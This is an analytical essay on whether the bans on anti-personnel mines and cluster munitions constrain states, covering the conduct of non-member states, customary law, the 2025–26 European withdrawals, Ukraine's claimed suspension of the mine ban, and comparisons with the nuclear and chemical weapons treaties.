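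The treaty also seems to have affected what the Pentagon built. Over more than 20 years, the Pentagon spent over $2 billion on possible replacements for anti-personnel mines. The original plan for one of them, a networked munition called Spider, included a mode in which the victim could set it off, which would have made it an anti-personnel mine under the treaty. The Pentagon later said that only a soldier would be able to fire Spider, and American forces have used it in combat.

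It is less clear that the treaty stopped the United States from making new mines. Bush's policy and Trump's first policy both allowed the purchase of non-persistent mines, and neither administration bought any. But the armed forces already had millions in storage, so they had little need for more. As the batteries in those mines run down, the Pentagon will have to decide by about 2033 whether to buy new mines or do without.

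## Russia, China, India and other states outside the bans

American restraint on mines had several causes, so the American record alone is not enough to establish whether a ban constrains states that reject it. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, South Korea and Myanmar have also stayed out of both bans. Comparing them gives a wider test, because they have different allies and arms industries, and only some are fighting the kind of war in which mines are useful.

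The table draws mainly on ICBL-CMC's 2025 survey of mines. It adds the 2026 survey's findings on mine use, which ABC News reported, and the latest findings from Mines Action Canada on cluster munitions.

| State | New mine use by its own forces | Anti-personnel mine production | Has declared an export moratorium | UN vote on the mine ban, December 2024 | New cluster munition production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
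| Russia | Yes, extensive | Active | Yes | Against | Yes |
| China | None found | Not known to be active | Yes | Did not oppose or abstain | Yes |
| India | None found | Active or in development | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Pakistan | None found | Not known to be active | Yes | Abstained | None found |
| Israel | None found | Stopped | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| South Korea | None found | Active or in development | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
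| Myanmar | Yes, extensive | Active | No | In favour | Yes |

Myanmar's vote is misleading because the ambassador who cast it represented the elected government that the army overthrew in 2021. The army, meanwhile, kept laying mines.

### Use, production, trade and stockpiles

In both surveys, the only governments outside the mine ban that laid mines were those of Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. North Korean soldiers have been mining their side of the demilitarised zone since late 2023, and several died or were injured doing it. North Korea has also reportedly mined its border with China to stop people leaving. In Iran, local reports blame the Revolutionary Guards for mines near the Afghan and Pakistani borders that have killed farmers and fuel carriers.

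But a few armies can lay many mines. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, reaching 1,540, the most since 2011.

More governments have recently used cluster munitions. Mines Action Canada names Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the ban on these weapons. Iran repeatedly fired cluster munitions into Israel in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025. Allegations against Israel, Pakistan and possibly the United States remain unconfirmed.

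Most of the states that stopped making anti-personnel mines joined the treaty. More than 50 states once made these mines, and as many as 40 have stopped. When ICBL-CMC counted them, 36 of the 40 were parties to the treaty. The other four were Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, which has since permitted production again.

India, by contrast, announced plans in 2020 to make more mines at home, and its army reportedly began to receive the first of 700,000 new Nipun blast mines at the end of 2021. South Korea's last known production was in 2011, when Hanwha made 4,000 mines. But in October 2024 another South Korean company displayed an artillery-delivered mine at an arms fair, and the government's procurement agency has scheduled mass production for 2030 or 2031.

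States outside the bans have changed their behavior most in trade. Nine of them declared export moratoria, and from 1999 until late 2024 ICBL-CMC never conclusively documented a transfer of anti-personnel mines between states. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) cited the absence of confirmed trade as a sign that the norm was "strikingly strong". Five months later the United States sent mines to Ukraine. States outside the bans still transfer cluster munitions to each other, and Russia fired North Korean-made ones in Ukraine in 2025.

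The figures on stockpiles are much less reliable than those on trade, though they appear to show more progress. ICBL-CMC estimated in 1999 that states outside the treaty held about 160 million anti-personnel mines, and it now thinks they may hold fewer than 50 million. Most of that drop comes from one revision. Researchers once put China's stock at 110 million, but in 2014 China told them it had fewer than five million. China may have destroyed the other 105 million or more, or it may never have had them. It may also count a container of scatterable mines as a single mine. Russia's 26.5 million mines make up more than half of the remaining total.

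### What the monitors can and cannot observe

ICBL-CMC works from official reports, interviews, news stories, photographs and posts by soldiers. It has no right to inspect anything and does not send researchers into war zones.

These sources are good evidence of which types of mine were used. Ukraine never stockpiled the PMN-4, a Russian blast mine, or the POM-3, which explodes when it senses footsteps, so their presence in Ukrainian fields suggests that Russia laid them. Some POM-3 equipment has markings from 2021, which shows that Russia was still making these mines the year before its full-scale invasion.

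It is harder to establish who laid a mine and when. In Myanmar, news outlets close to the army or the resistance report casualties that they blame on the other side, and few report those blamed on their own side. Researchers often infer recent use from the victim's routine. If a farmer steps on a mine on a path he walks every day, someone probably laid it recently.

Evidence about production depends heavily on how open a country is. Researchers found Indian tenders for mine components in a public database and used South Korea's freedom of information rules to ask about production there. South Korean officials reported no production from 2020 to 2023, but did not answer in 2025. China and North Korea offer no comparable access, so "not known to be active" is weaker evidence of restraint in China than it would be in South Korea.

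Secret exports may also go unnoticed until someone finds the mines. Iran claims that it stopped exporting mines in 1997, but between 2002 and 2004 deminers in Afghanistan cleared many hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000. In August 2025 the Iranian defence ministry's export centre was advertising two types of anti-personnel mine.

### The case that the ban constrains outsiders

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower uses the mine ban to challenge the view that law needs the backing of major powers. He argues that the treaty set a new social standard, which changed how outsiders behave, including the United States. According to a review of the book in E-International Relations, Bower qualifies this claim. Several outsiders have partly adapted to the norm and accept that a complete ban should come one day, while others look for alternative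 legal frameworks that let them avoid it. The obvious candidate for such a framework is Amended Protocol II.

Richard Price, in *Emerging Customary Norms and Anti-Personnel Landmines* (2004), looked for early signs of a rule against landmines that would bind all states. His approach gives weight to what states say as well as what they do. If a government outside the treaty feels it has to justify keeping mines, mines are no longer an ordinary weapon.

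States outside the Mine Ban Treaty often justify staying out or using mines. When the UN General Assembly voted on its annual resolution supporting the treaty in 2024, Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea said they shared its humanitarian aims but that security needs kept them out. Officials in Myanmar told researchers in 2019 that the army laid mines where its units were small and under attack, and that it warned nearby villages. The designers of Russia's POM-3 mine claimed in 2015 that its sensor could tell soldiers from civilians by their footsteps.

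Support for the resolution has also grown, from 142 votes in 1997 to 173 in 2024. Of the 33 states then outside the treaty, one opposed the resolution and 14 abstained, so the other 18 voted for it or did not vote. More than a dozen countries, including Finland, Oman and Sri Lanka, joined the treaty after years of voting for the resolution. But voting and explaining a vote require almost nothing of a government, and India has ordered 700,000 mines despite repeating its explanation for years.

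The long halt in exports is better evidence because it required governments to refuse customers. ICBL-CMC credits the campaign against mines and the stigma that the treaty created. The campaign probably deserves more credit, because the halt began in the mid-1990s, before the treaty existed. Exporters also gave up little, since mines are cheap and any country with a modest arms industry can make its own. Still, many wars were fought in the following 25 years, and a state with millions of surplus mines could have armed an ally at almost no cost. Stigma is the most plausible explanation for this restraint.

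Bower's argument also requires that members can put pressure on outsiders. Allies got American cluster munitions removed from Norway and Britain, but their pressure over American mines for Ukraine failed in November 2024. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern. On 29 November more than two dozen states repeated it in a joint statement at the mine ban treaty's review conference, and three days later Washington announced a second shipment. Russia is even less exposed to such pressure. Its closest ally, Belarus, belongs to the mine ban treaty but depends too heavily on Russia to press it.

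### Selection and military need

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom set out the sceptical view of treaty compliance in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), before either ban existed. They observed that states mostly obey the treaties they join, but argued that this may be only because the treaties require little of them. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. They expected deep treaties to need enforcement, because states would gain more by cheating.

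By that measure, the mine ban was shallow for many of its members. Many had no stockpile to destroy. Others destroyed tens of millions of mines between them, but a state that did not expect to use its mines gave up little by destroying them.

ICBL-CMC's 2025 survey found new mine use by the government of one of the Mine Ban Treaty's 166 parties, Ukraine, and by four of the 31 governments outside it (0.6% against 13%). The treaty may explain part of that gap, but governments that expected to need mines also had the best reason not to join, so a simple comparison of members and outsiders is weak evidence of the treaty's effect.

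Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) addresses this problem using a different treaty. Earlier research had found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting currency payments mostly kept to it. Von Stein built a statistical model that allowed for the unobserved reasons why governments accept such a rule, and found that the legal commitment itself seemed to have little effect.

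Research on the two weapons bans relies mainly on case studies and counts. A similar statistical test would be difficult because only about 30 states are outside the mine ban, few of them have fought long ground wars since 1999, and nobody kept a systematic worldwide record of mine use before then.

A rougher check is to compare how a state treats the two weapons when it has joined only one of the bans, because its government and its enemies are the same in both cases. Thailand and Ukraine are each party to the mine ban only. In July 2025 Thailand invoked that treaty to demand an explanation from Cambodia for mines that had injured Thai soldiers, and in the same year it used cluster munitions against Cambodia. Ukraine openly asked for cluster munitions and fired them. But in June 2024 it told other members of the mine ban that it was complying with the treaty, and it opened a criminal investigation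 into reports that its own troops had used mines.

Joining a treaty therefore seems to affect what a government does, or at least what it will admit to. Two cases cannot establish much, though, and Thailand may have had more use for cluster munitions than for mines. The cases also count against the idea that stigma restrains states that have not joined a treaty, because both countries used the weapon they had not renounced even though mines and cluster munitions harm civilians in much the same way.

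Among states that never joined either ban, military need predicts mine use fairly well. In December 2001, after an attack on India's parliament, India and Pakistan massed their armies along their border. Over the next seven months the Indian army laid an estimated two million mines there, and Pakistan mined its own side. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days, mostly with aircraft, missiles and drones, and ICBL-CMC reported no new mines by either army. The simpler explanation for the difference is that neither army expected to have to stop a ground invasion in 2025, but the norm against mines also had more than twenty years to grow between these crises, which might explain it instead.

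China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its restraint has hardly been tested. Israel is a more informative case because it has fought in Gaza and Lebanon since October 2023, and the surveys do not list it as a user of mines. But its forces were mostly attacking with air support, and mines are mainly useful to an army trying to hold ground.

### Russia in Ukraine and the army in Myanmar

An explanation based on need can fit any outcome if need is judged afterwards, so a fair test has to define it beforehand, for example as an army that owns mines, must hold ground and faces attacks on foot. Russia in Ukraine met all three conditions by late 2022, and the Myanmar army has met them throughout its civil war. If need explains mine use, both would use mines heavily. Bower's view is harder to turn into a prediction, but it implies that both would at least limit their use somewhat, conceal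 it or face consequences for it.

Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine, the most widespread use anywhere in decades. Russian forces also laid mines in Chechnya after the treaty opened for signature. Russia has done little to conceal its use of mines in Ukraine. Telegram channels linked to the Russian military have published footage of drones dropping PFM mines on residential areas of Kherson, where the mines injured several people.

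Russia also appears to have broken the weaker treaty it joined. Amended Protocol II requires air-dropped mines to self-destruct. Russian engineers have posted evidence of drones laying PMN-4s, and ICBL-CMC mentions no self-destruct mechanism in its description of that mine. In November 2024, Ukraine and 45 other delegations formally complained that Russia was failing to comply with the parent convention and its protocols. If Russia disregards rules it accepted, its refusal to join the stricter treaty can explain only part of its conduct.

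Ukraine and at least 46 other countries have condemned Russia's mine use or expressed concern about it. They include Georgia, South Korea and the United States, which were themselves outside the ban. Most of these governments opposed the invasion anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the criticism was about mines. Russia then hardened its position instead of justifying itself more carefully. After abstaining on the UN resolution for 25 years, it became the first country to vote against it in 2023. No other state has done so, and even Iran and North Korea still abstain.

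Myanmar's army was already using mines before the civil war, and has used them in every year since ICBL-CMC's first survey in 1999. Its use grew after the coup. The army's opponents captured mines made in Myanmar from its troops in every month from January 2022 to August 2025, in almost every part of the country. Nearly two-thirds of Myanmar's townships now have some contamination, and mines and other explosives killed or injured 1,891 people there in 2025.

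The army's treatment of civilians also suggests that stigma does not restrain it. In January 2024 soldiers reportedly demanded 1.5 million kyats, about $700, from a farmer whose cow had stepped on one of their mines. When he could not pay, they butchered the cow. Researchers have also found evidence that soldiers forced villagers to walk ahead of them through mined areas. The halt in the international mine trade made no difference to the army because it makes its own mines. The resistance groups fighting it also lay mines.

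Military need better explains both countries' decisions about using mines in wartime, while Bower's view better explains the export halt and Russia's isolation at the United Nations. The two views are partly compatible, since a norm could discourage states outside the ban from using mines when they would gain little, but fail to restrain them in a major ground war. That would still prevent some deaths, but it is much less than the ban's supporters hoped for.

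### Whether either ban has become customary law

If states in general followed the mine ban because they regarded it as law, it would be customary international law and could bind Russia and Myanmar without their consent.

The treaty's 162 parties are weaker evidence than they seem that the ban is a rule outside the treaty. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice reasoned that when states follow a rule because a treaty binds them, this does not show that the rule exists outside the treaty. The court also looked for support among the states whose interests a rule specially affects. For mines, these would include countries with large stockpiles or contested borders and the countries that suffer most from mines. Many of the mine-affected countries have joined, but Russia, India, Pakistan, both Koreas and the United States have not, and their militaries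 plan on being able to use mines.

The UN votes do not create a customary ban that binds states outside the treaties. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to find such a ban in General Assembly resolutions that many states had opposed or abstained on. Only 15 states withheld support from the mine resolution in 2024, but they include four of the five largest holders of mines outside the treaty. Even some states that vote for the resolution do not accept a duty to give up mines. Singapore voted in favour while defending the right of states to acquire arms for self-defence and warning that a blanket ban might be counterproductive.

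Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck, in the ICRC's *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2005), concluded that custom did not yet prohibit anti-personnel mines. They found narrower duties that bind every state, such as taking particular care to limit mines' indiscriminate effects and recording their locations as far as possible. They also thought an obligation to eliminate the weapon was emerging. That was a reasonable forecast in 2005, when more states were joining the ban and stockpiles were shrinking, but events of the past four years have made such an obligation look much less likely.

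A ban on exporting mines was the most plausible candidate for a customary rule, because both treaty members and non-members had long stopped trading them. But a moratorium is usually a policy that a government can end, and few exporters described theirs as a legal duty. The American shipments then broke the halt in exports.

The cluster munition ban is further from becoming customary law. It has 50 fewer parties, and in the latest survey researchers found new production in nine countries, including Poland and Romania. The general laws of war still limit how armies use these weapons. In 2007 a UN tribunal convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb with cluster warheads. The ruling did not depend on a ban on cluster munitions, because firing such an inaccurate weapon into a city was an indiscriminate attack.

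Members of the mine ban have been careful about claiming that it binds states outside it. In the declaration they adopted in Siem Reap, Cambodia, in November 2024, they condemned mine use "by any actor" and called on all states to obey humanitarian law, but called only on parties to obey the treaty. Austria was similarly careful in June 2025, when five members were leaving so that they could use mines again. It hoped the five would recommit never to use, produce or transfer mines, a promise that would add little if customary law already bound them.

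## Members that left or suspended the bans, 2024 to 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, and all five gave Russia as the reason. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition ban in March 2025. Ukraine, which cannot lawfully leave the mine ban while it is at war, told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead.

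Neither ban makes a party's duties depend on what its neighbours do, so Russia's conduct did not release these countries from their promises, but it did make the promises look unfair and dangerous. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence pointed out that Russia was outside the mine ban treaty, had vast stocks of mines and was using them heavily against Ukraine, a member. Global Rift reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry similarly complained that Russia's mass use of mines gave "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

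But the rules were just as unequal when the five countries joined, between 2003 and 2012, because Russia was already outside the treaty and held tens of millions of mines. Its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made its other neighbours think it more likely that they would have to stop Russian infantry on their own soil. A country in that position would want mines even if the attacker had none, so the invasion explains the exits better than Russia's refusal to join the treaty.

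### The order of the exits

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and six months later it became the first state to do so. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland's prime minister announced a similar plan in April. All five parliaments then approved withdrawal through a formal but rushed process, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

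| State | Treaty | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2011 | September 2024 | March 2025 |
| Estonia | Mine Ban Treaty | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Mine Ban Treaty | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
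| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The Arms Control Association describes these as the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

### Six months' notice and the bar on leaving during a war

The two bans have nearly identical withdrawal clauses, each in Article 20. A state that wants to leave must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. Nobody rules on whether the reasons are good enough. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice, but if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

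Poland, for example, was at peace when it gave notice in August 2025. If Russia had attacked in January 2026, Poland would have had to either fight the whole war without anti-personnel mines or break the treaty.

None of the five was at war on its exit date, so all of them left lawfully. ICDS, an Estonian defence research institute, argues that Ukraine's position helps to explain their timing, because they saw that a country already under attack could not leave. The drafters barred wartime withdrawal to hold members to the ban when they would most want to break it, but this also gave countries that expected to be attacked a reason to leave early.

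The treaty's rule on leaving during a war was probably not the main reason members left before one. The treaty also forbids production and stockpiling, so a member that waited for an invasion would have had almost no mines to lay, even if it could have left immediately. Finland expects to start making new mines about two years after its exit. A country that wanted mines ready for the first weeks of a war therefore had to leave years ahead, regardless of the wartime rule.

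### Ukraine's claim to have suspended the treaty

On 29 June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had signed a decree proposing that Ukraine withdraw. Under Article 20 the withdrawal could not have taken effect until the war ended. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called the proposal "effectively a symbolic move to gain political cover".

In July, Ukraine changed its approach and notified the United Nations that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the Mine Ban Treaty. Suspension pauses a member's duties without ending its membership. The treaty has no clause that allows this, so Ukraine had to rely on general treaty law.

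Its foreign ministry argued that the circumstances of the war "did not exist and could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine signed in 1999 and ratified in 2005. ICDS interprets this as an appeal to the rule on fundamental changes of circumstances, in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state that invokes the rule must show three things:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
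- The earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent to the treaty.
- The change radically transforms the duties that the state still has to perform.

The International Court of Justice accepts that this rule is customary law but applies it strictly. In 1997 the court rejected Hungary's attempt to use the rule to escape a treaty with Slovakia about dams on the Danube.

Ukraine's strongest argument is that nobody foresaw an invasion on this scale, but the war has not transformed what the treaty requires. The ban is mainly meant to stop parties from laying anti-personnel mines in wartime, and they promise "never under any circumstances" to use them. At the launch of the 2025 Landmine Monitor, a speaker explained that the drafters had taken this phrase from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it already had an established meaning, according to UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press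 conference* (2025).

The drafters had also considered members that might want to leave during a war, since Article 20 covers that case. The United States reportedly asked in Oslo for a right to leave when attacked, but did not get it. Ukraine's own conduct also weakens its case, because it remained a party for eleven years after Russia seized Crimea and told the other members as late as June 2024 that it was complying.

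The Swiss government decided on 15 October 2025 to object to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty as incompatible with international law, according to Counter-IED Report. Canada has also said that the treaty does not allow suspension. At their annual meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, the parties affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to "further engage" with them.

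They went no further. ICDS notes that other parties could try to take Ukraine to court, but they would first have to establish that any party can enforce the treaty's duties, even one the breach has not harmed. Many of the governments that could sue are also supplying Ukraine with weapons and money, so a lawsuit is unlikely.

Ukraine formally remains a party, but its forces have kept using mines. According to UN News, the 2025 survey found signs that they had delivered some by drone. The 2026 survey again listed Ukraine among the governments using mines.

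### How the other members responded to the exits

The parties debated the planned withdrawals for five hours in Geneva in June 2025, a week before the first withdrawal notices. A group of African countries led by South Africa asked the five withdrawing states to "reconsider and return to negotiation table". The five went ahead, although the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he was "gravely concerned" and 101 Nobel laureates signed an appeal against leaving.

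In December the parties expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this language was too weak. Other delegations acknowledged the departing countries' security concerns.

The parties were firmer about Ukraine's suspension than about the five withdrawals, although only Ukraine was under attack. They had good reason, because a state that withdraws gives six months' notice and leaves the rule unchanged for everyone else. If the parties had accepted a wartime suspension, any member could have dropped the ban as soon as it wanted to use mines in a war.

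The withdrawals were particularly difficult for the European Union, because all five states are members and the EU has long promoted the treaty and paid for mine clearance. The EU reaffirmed its support for the treaty in April 2025. Amnesty International's *The ghost of a century past* criticises it for refusing "even to utter words of condemnation" when its members left.

By early 2026 the members could do little except try to persuade. When Poland announced that it might produce mines and lay them along its borders, the treaty's president, the Zambian ambassador Eunice M. Tembo Luambia, responded with a public statement, *Convention President on Potential Production and Deployment of AP Mines in Europe*. Poland was no longer a party to the treaty and did not have to explain its plans to the members.

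Canada leads the NATO force stationed in Latvia, but its soldiers may not lay anti-personnel mines or help Latvian soldiers lay them, which will be a practical problem if there is a war. The mine ban has no clause like Article 21 of the cluster munition ban, so the allies will have to agree in advance on who does what near a Latvian minefield. Canada has so far expressed regret about the withdrawals and blamed Russia for them.

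### New production, but no new minefields

According to ABC News, the 2026 survey does not list any of the five countries among the governments that laid new mines. An October 2025 article carried by Counter-IED Report described plans for a 2,000-mile stretch of mined areas along NATO's border with Russia and Belarus. The governments themselves describe a more limited plan to keep the mines in storage unless there is a war.

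Finland's plans are the most detailed. Its armed forces want to buy one million anti-personnel mines from Finnish companies for about €100 million, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). They hope production will start in 2028. Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026) reported that the plan in January was to have the first models in 2027. In October the army was still asking companies whether they were interested, and about half a dozen had the capacity to make the mines.

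Finland's army wants two types of anti-personnel mine, both similar to those it gave up in 2012. One is a tube that soldiers attach to a tree or other support and connect to a tripwire. The other lies on or under the ground and explodes when someone steps on it. Until the new mines are ready, Finland will rely on directional fragmentation charges it already owns, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Begin Purchasing and Manufacturing Anti-Personnel Mines in 2026*. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, told Demokraatti that soldiers would train with harmless devices and lay no live mines in peacetime.

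Mikkonen also explained why Finland has to make its own mines. Most of the countries that sell it weapons still belong to the treaty and cannot make anti-personnel mines. Its suppliers outside the treaty include the United States, South Korea and Israel. The ban on the remaining members therefore still makes it harder for Finland to rearm, even though Finland is no longer bound. This effect may not last, because Mikkonen thinks Poland and the Baltic states might be interested in Finnish mines.

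Poland's numbers are larger but less clear. Belma, a state-owned manufacturer, is preparing for Polish demand of five to six million mines, according to The Independent's *Poland ready to lay mines for ‘East Shield’ amid Russian threat*. East Shield is a line of fortifications along 800 kilometres of Poland's eastern border. The figure includes anti-tank and other mines, and Poland has not said how many would be anti-personnel. RBC-Ukraine reported that Belma was making about 100,000 mines a year in late 2025 and expected to be able to make up to 1.2 million in 2026. Even at the higher rate, meeting the demand would take four or five years.

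Just before Poland's exit took effect, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country would "soon" be able to mine its eastern borders within 48 hours if necessary. Kyiv Post's *Poland Exits Landmine Ban Treaty, Plans to Deploy Mines Along Eastern Border* reports that he had been watching a demonstration of an unmanned vehicle that lays anti-tank mines.

Lithuania has announced plans to produce anti-personnel mines too. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia are building the Baltic Defence Line, a belt of bunkers, anti-tank barriers and natural obstacles up to 50 kilometres deep. They agreed on it in 2024, when all three still belonged to the treaty. The plan now includes anti-personnel mines, but only for use once fighting starts.

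The old duty to destroy stockpiles explains much of this delay. Finland finished destroying about a million mines in 2015, and Poland had destroyed more than a million by 2016. Mikkonen says mines can last over 50 years in storage, which means many of the Finnish ones might still have worked. Finland now plans to buy about as many as it destroyed.

### The military case and the replies to it

The five governments want mines because they are cheap and slow down infantry. Russia has a far larger army than any of them, and an attacker must stop at a minefield, search for mines and clear a path under fire. Mines can also channel an attacker into the defender's fire, as Hegseth argued for the United States. ICDS adds that mines wound soldiers whom others must then treat and evacuate, and that the fear of mines slows units that have not yet met any. It also thinks announcing this may discourage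 Russia from attacking, which is plausible but nearly impossible to test.

The main evidence comes from Ukraine. In late 2022, after Ukrainian forces had retaken more than 6,000 square kilometres in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions, Russia built a fortified line over 800 kilometres long with dense minefields. The line did much to stop Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive.

This shows that minefields work, but not how much the anti-personnel mines added. ICDS says its tactical discussion covers landmines of all kinds, and the Russian line also had anti-tank mines, trenches and artillery. Members could already lay anti-tank mines and use charges that a soldier sets off on command, so by leaving, the five gained the right to use mines that a person on foot triggers. Those mines matter most against infantry advancing without vehicles, as Russian troops were doing in Ukraine in late 2024.

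Some delegations at the December 2025 meeting denied that any military usefulness could outweigh the human harm. There are also military reasons to doubt how useful the mines would be. Drones can now find and attack small groups of infantry, a job armies used to give to mines. A defender that loses ground also has to retake it through its own minefields. This applies particularly to the Baltic states, which are so small that a Russian advance of 50 kilometres would take a large part of any one of them. Anti-personnel mines would probably still help these armies in the first days of an invasion, but nobody has published good evidence of how much they would add to anti-tank mines and drones.

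The humanitarian objection is that the five governments are mainly endangering their own people, since the mines would be in their own fields and forests. Local authorities in Finland and Poland still get requests to clear explosives left from the Second World War, more than 80 years after it ended, according to Human Rights Watch. Most of Finland's mine injuries happened in Lapland after that war. In Ukraine, where both sides have laid mines, almost a quarter of the country may be contaminated with mines and unexploded ordnance.

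Mikkonen answers that Finland will know where its mines are and can clear them afterwards. Records make clearance much quicker and safer, but they are most reliable for minefields that soldiers lay calmly along a fixed line. A retreating army often has to lay mines in a hurry and may lose the records along with the ground. His assurance, though good for a short war near the border, is therefore much weaker for a long one.

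### Why Norway stayed

Before the withdrawals, eight parties to the Mine Ban Treaty had a land border with Russia. Five of them have left, Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, and Belarus is Russia's ally. Of the eight, only Norway sees Russia as a threat and still accepts the ban in full.

Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Reuters in April 2025 that his government regretted Finland's decision. He warned that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for warring groups elsewhere to use them.

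Norway needs mines less than Finland does. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, compared with more than 1,300 for Finland's, and lies in the Arctic, far from most Norwegians. Border length cannot be the whole explanation, because Estonia and Latvia each share only about 300 kilometres with Russia. But an invasion of either country would quickly reach much of its population, and neither has much room to retreat.

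Norway has also been more committed to the bans than Finland. It hosted the conference that produced the Mine Ban Treaty and started the process that led to the ban on cluster munitions. Finland rejected the mine treaty in 1997 and joined only fifteen years later. Norway's low need for mines and its attachment to the treaty were both reasons to stay, so its case cannot show which mattered more.

The five also made leaving easier for one another. Four of the defence ministers announced their recommendation together, after what the Lithuanian ministry called an intense debate, and said they wanted common principles for protecting the border. Leaving alone would have drawn all the criticism to one government, and staying in while its neighbours left would have created a gap in the shared defensive line. Norway was not part of this group.

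### Whether an exemption or a delay would have kept the others in

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids reservations, so any exception for the five countries' eastern borders would have had to be written into the treaty itself. The options the negotiators had in 1997 would have worked very differently.

A transition period like the nine years that the United States requested in Oslo would not have helped. Counted from the date each country joined, it would have ended by 2015 for the Baltic states and in 2021 for Finland, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A fixed delay suits a government that expects to need a weapon less over time, but these governments came to need mines more.

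A geographic exemption like the one the United States wanted for Korea would probably have kept the five in the treaty, because it would have let them use mines where they expect to use them. They would still have had to file annual reports, clear the land afterwards and refrain from selling mines abroad. But the exemption would have had to cover making and storing mines as well as laying them. Other members with dangerous borders, such as Thailand and Cambodia, would have had an equal claim to an exemption, and supporters of the ban in Oslo had feared such requests.

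An emergency clause that let members store mines but lay them only if another state invaded would have come closest to what the five now say they want. Switzerland proposed something similar for cluster munitions in Dublin, though only for a limited time. Finland and the Baltic states describe their present policy in almost the same terms as such a clause, so it would probably have kept at least some of them in the treaty.

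An emergency clause would also have removed the duty to destroy stockpiles, the part of the treaty that has worked best, for any government that could say it felt threatened. Under the strict text, Finland and Poland stayed in the treaty for about thirteen years and destroyed more than two million of their mines. With an emergency clause, both countries might have stayed longer but kept those mines.

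## Existing arsenals and non-members in the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 let no country keep chemical weapons. The NPT now has 191 parties and the convention has 193, including the United States, Russia and China in both cases. Both treaties also restrict civilian trade with states outside them, unlike the bans on mines and cluster munitions.

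### The 1967 cut-off and what the five promised

The five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. China, the last of them to test a bomb, did so in 1964, before the treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967. Every other country could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, according to the text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Each of these countries had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its civilian nuclear material.

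The five promised less in return. They must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. All parties have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and those able to share it must help the others. The treaty also offered cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, but nobody ever supplied them. Under Article VI, every party must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline and does not require the five to destroy any warheads.

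The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally gave non-nuclear states some leverage, because the parties had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Regular renewals would have let non-nuclear states demand progress on disarmament each time. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

States without nuclear weapons have struggled to get firmer promises since then. At the May 2026 review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that one deleted line had said that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply indefinite possession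 of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, Ireland, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility.

The immediate obstacle at the conference was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. Resentment of the treaty's unequal terms did not cause the failure, and by then only North Korea had ever announced that it was leaving the treaty. Non-nuclear states resent those terms, but most still gain from the treaty because it restrains their neighbours.

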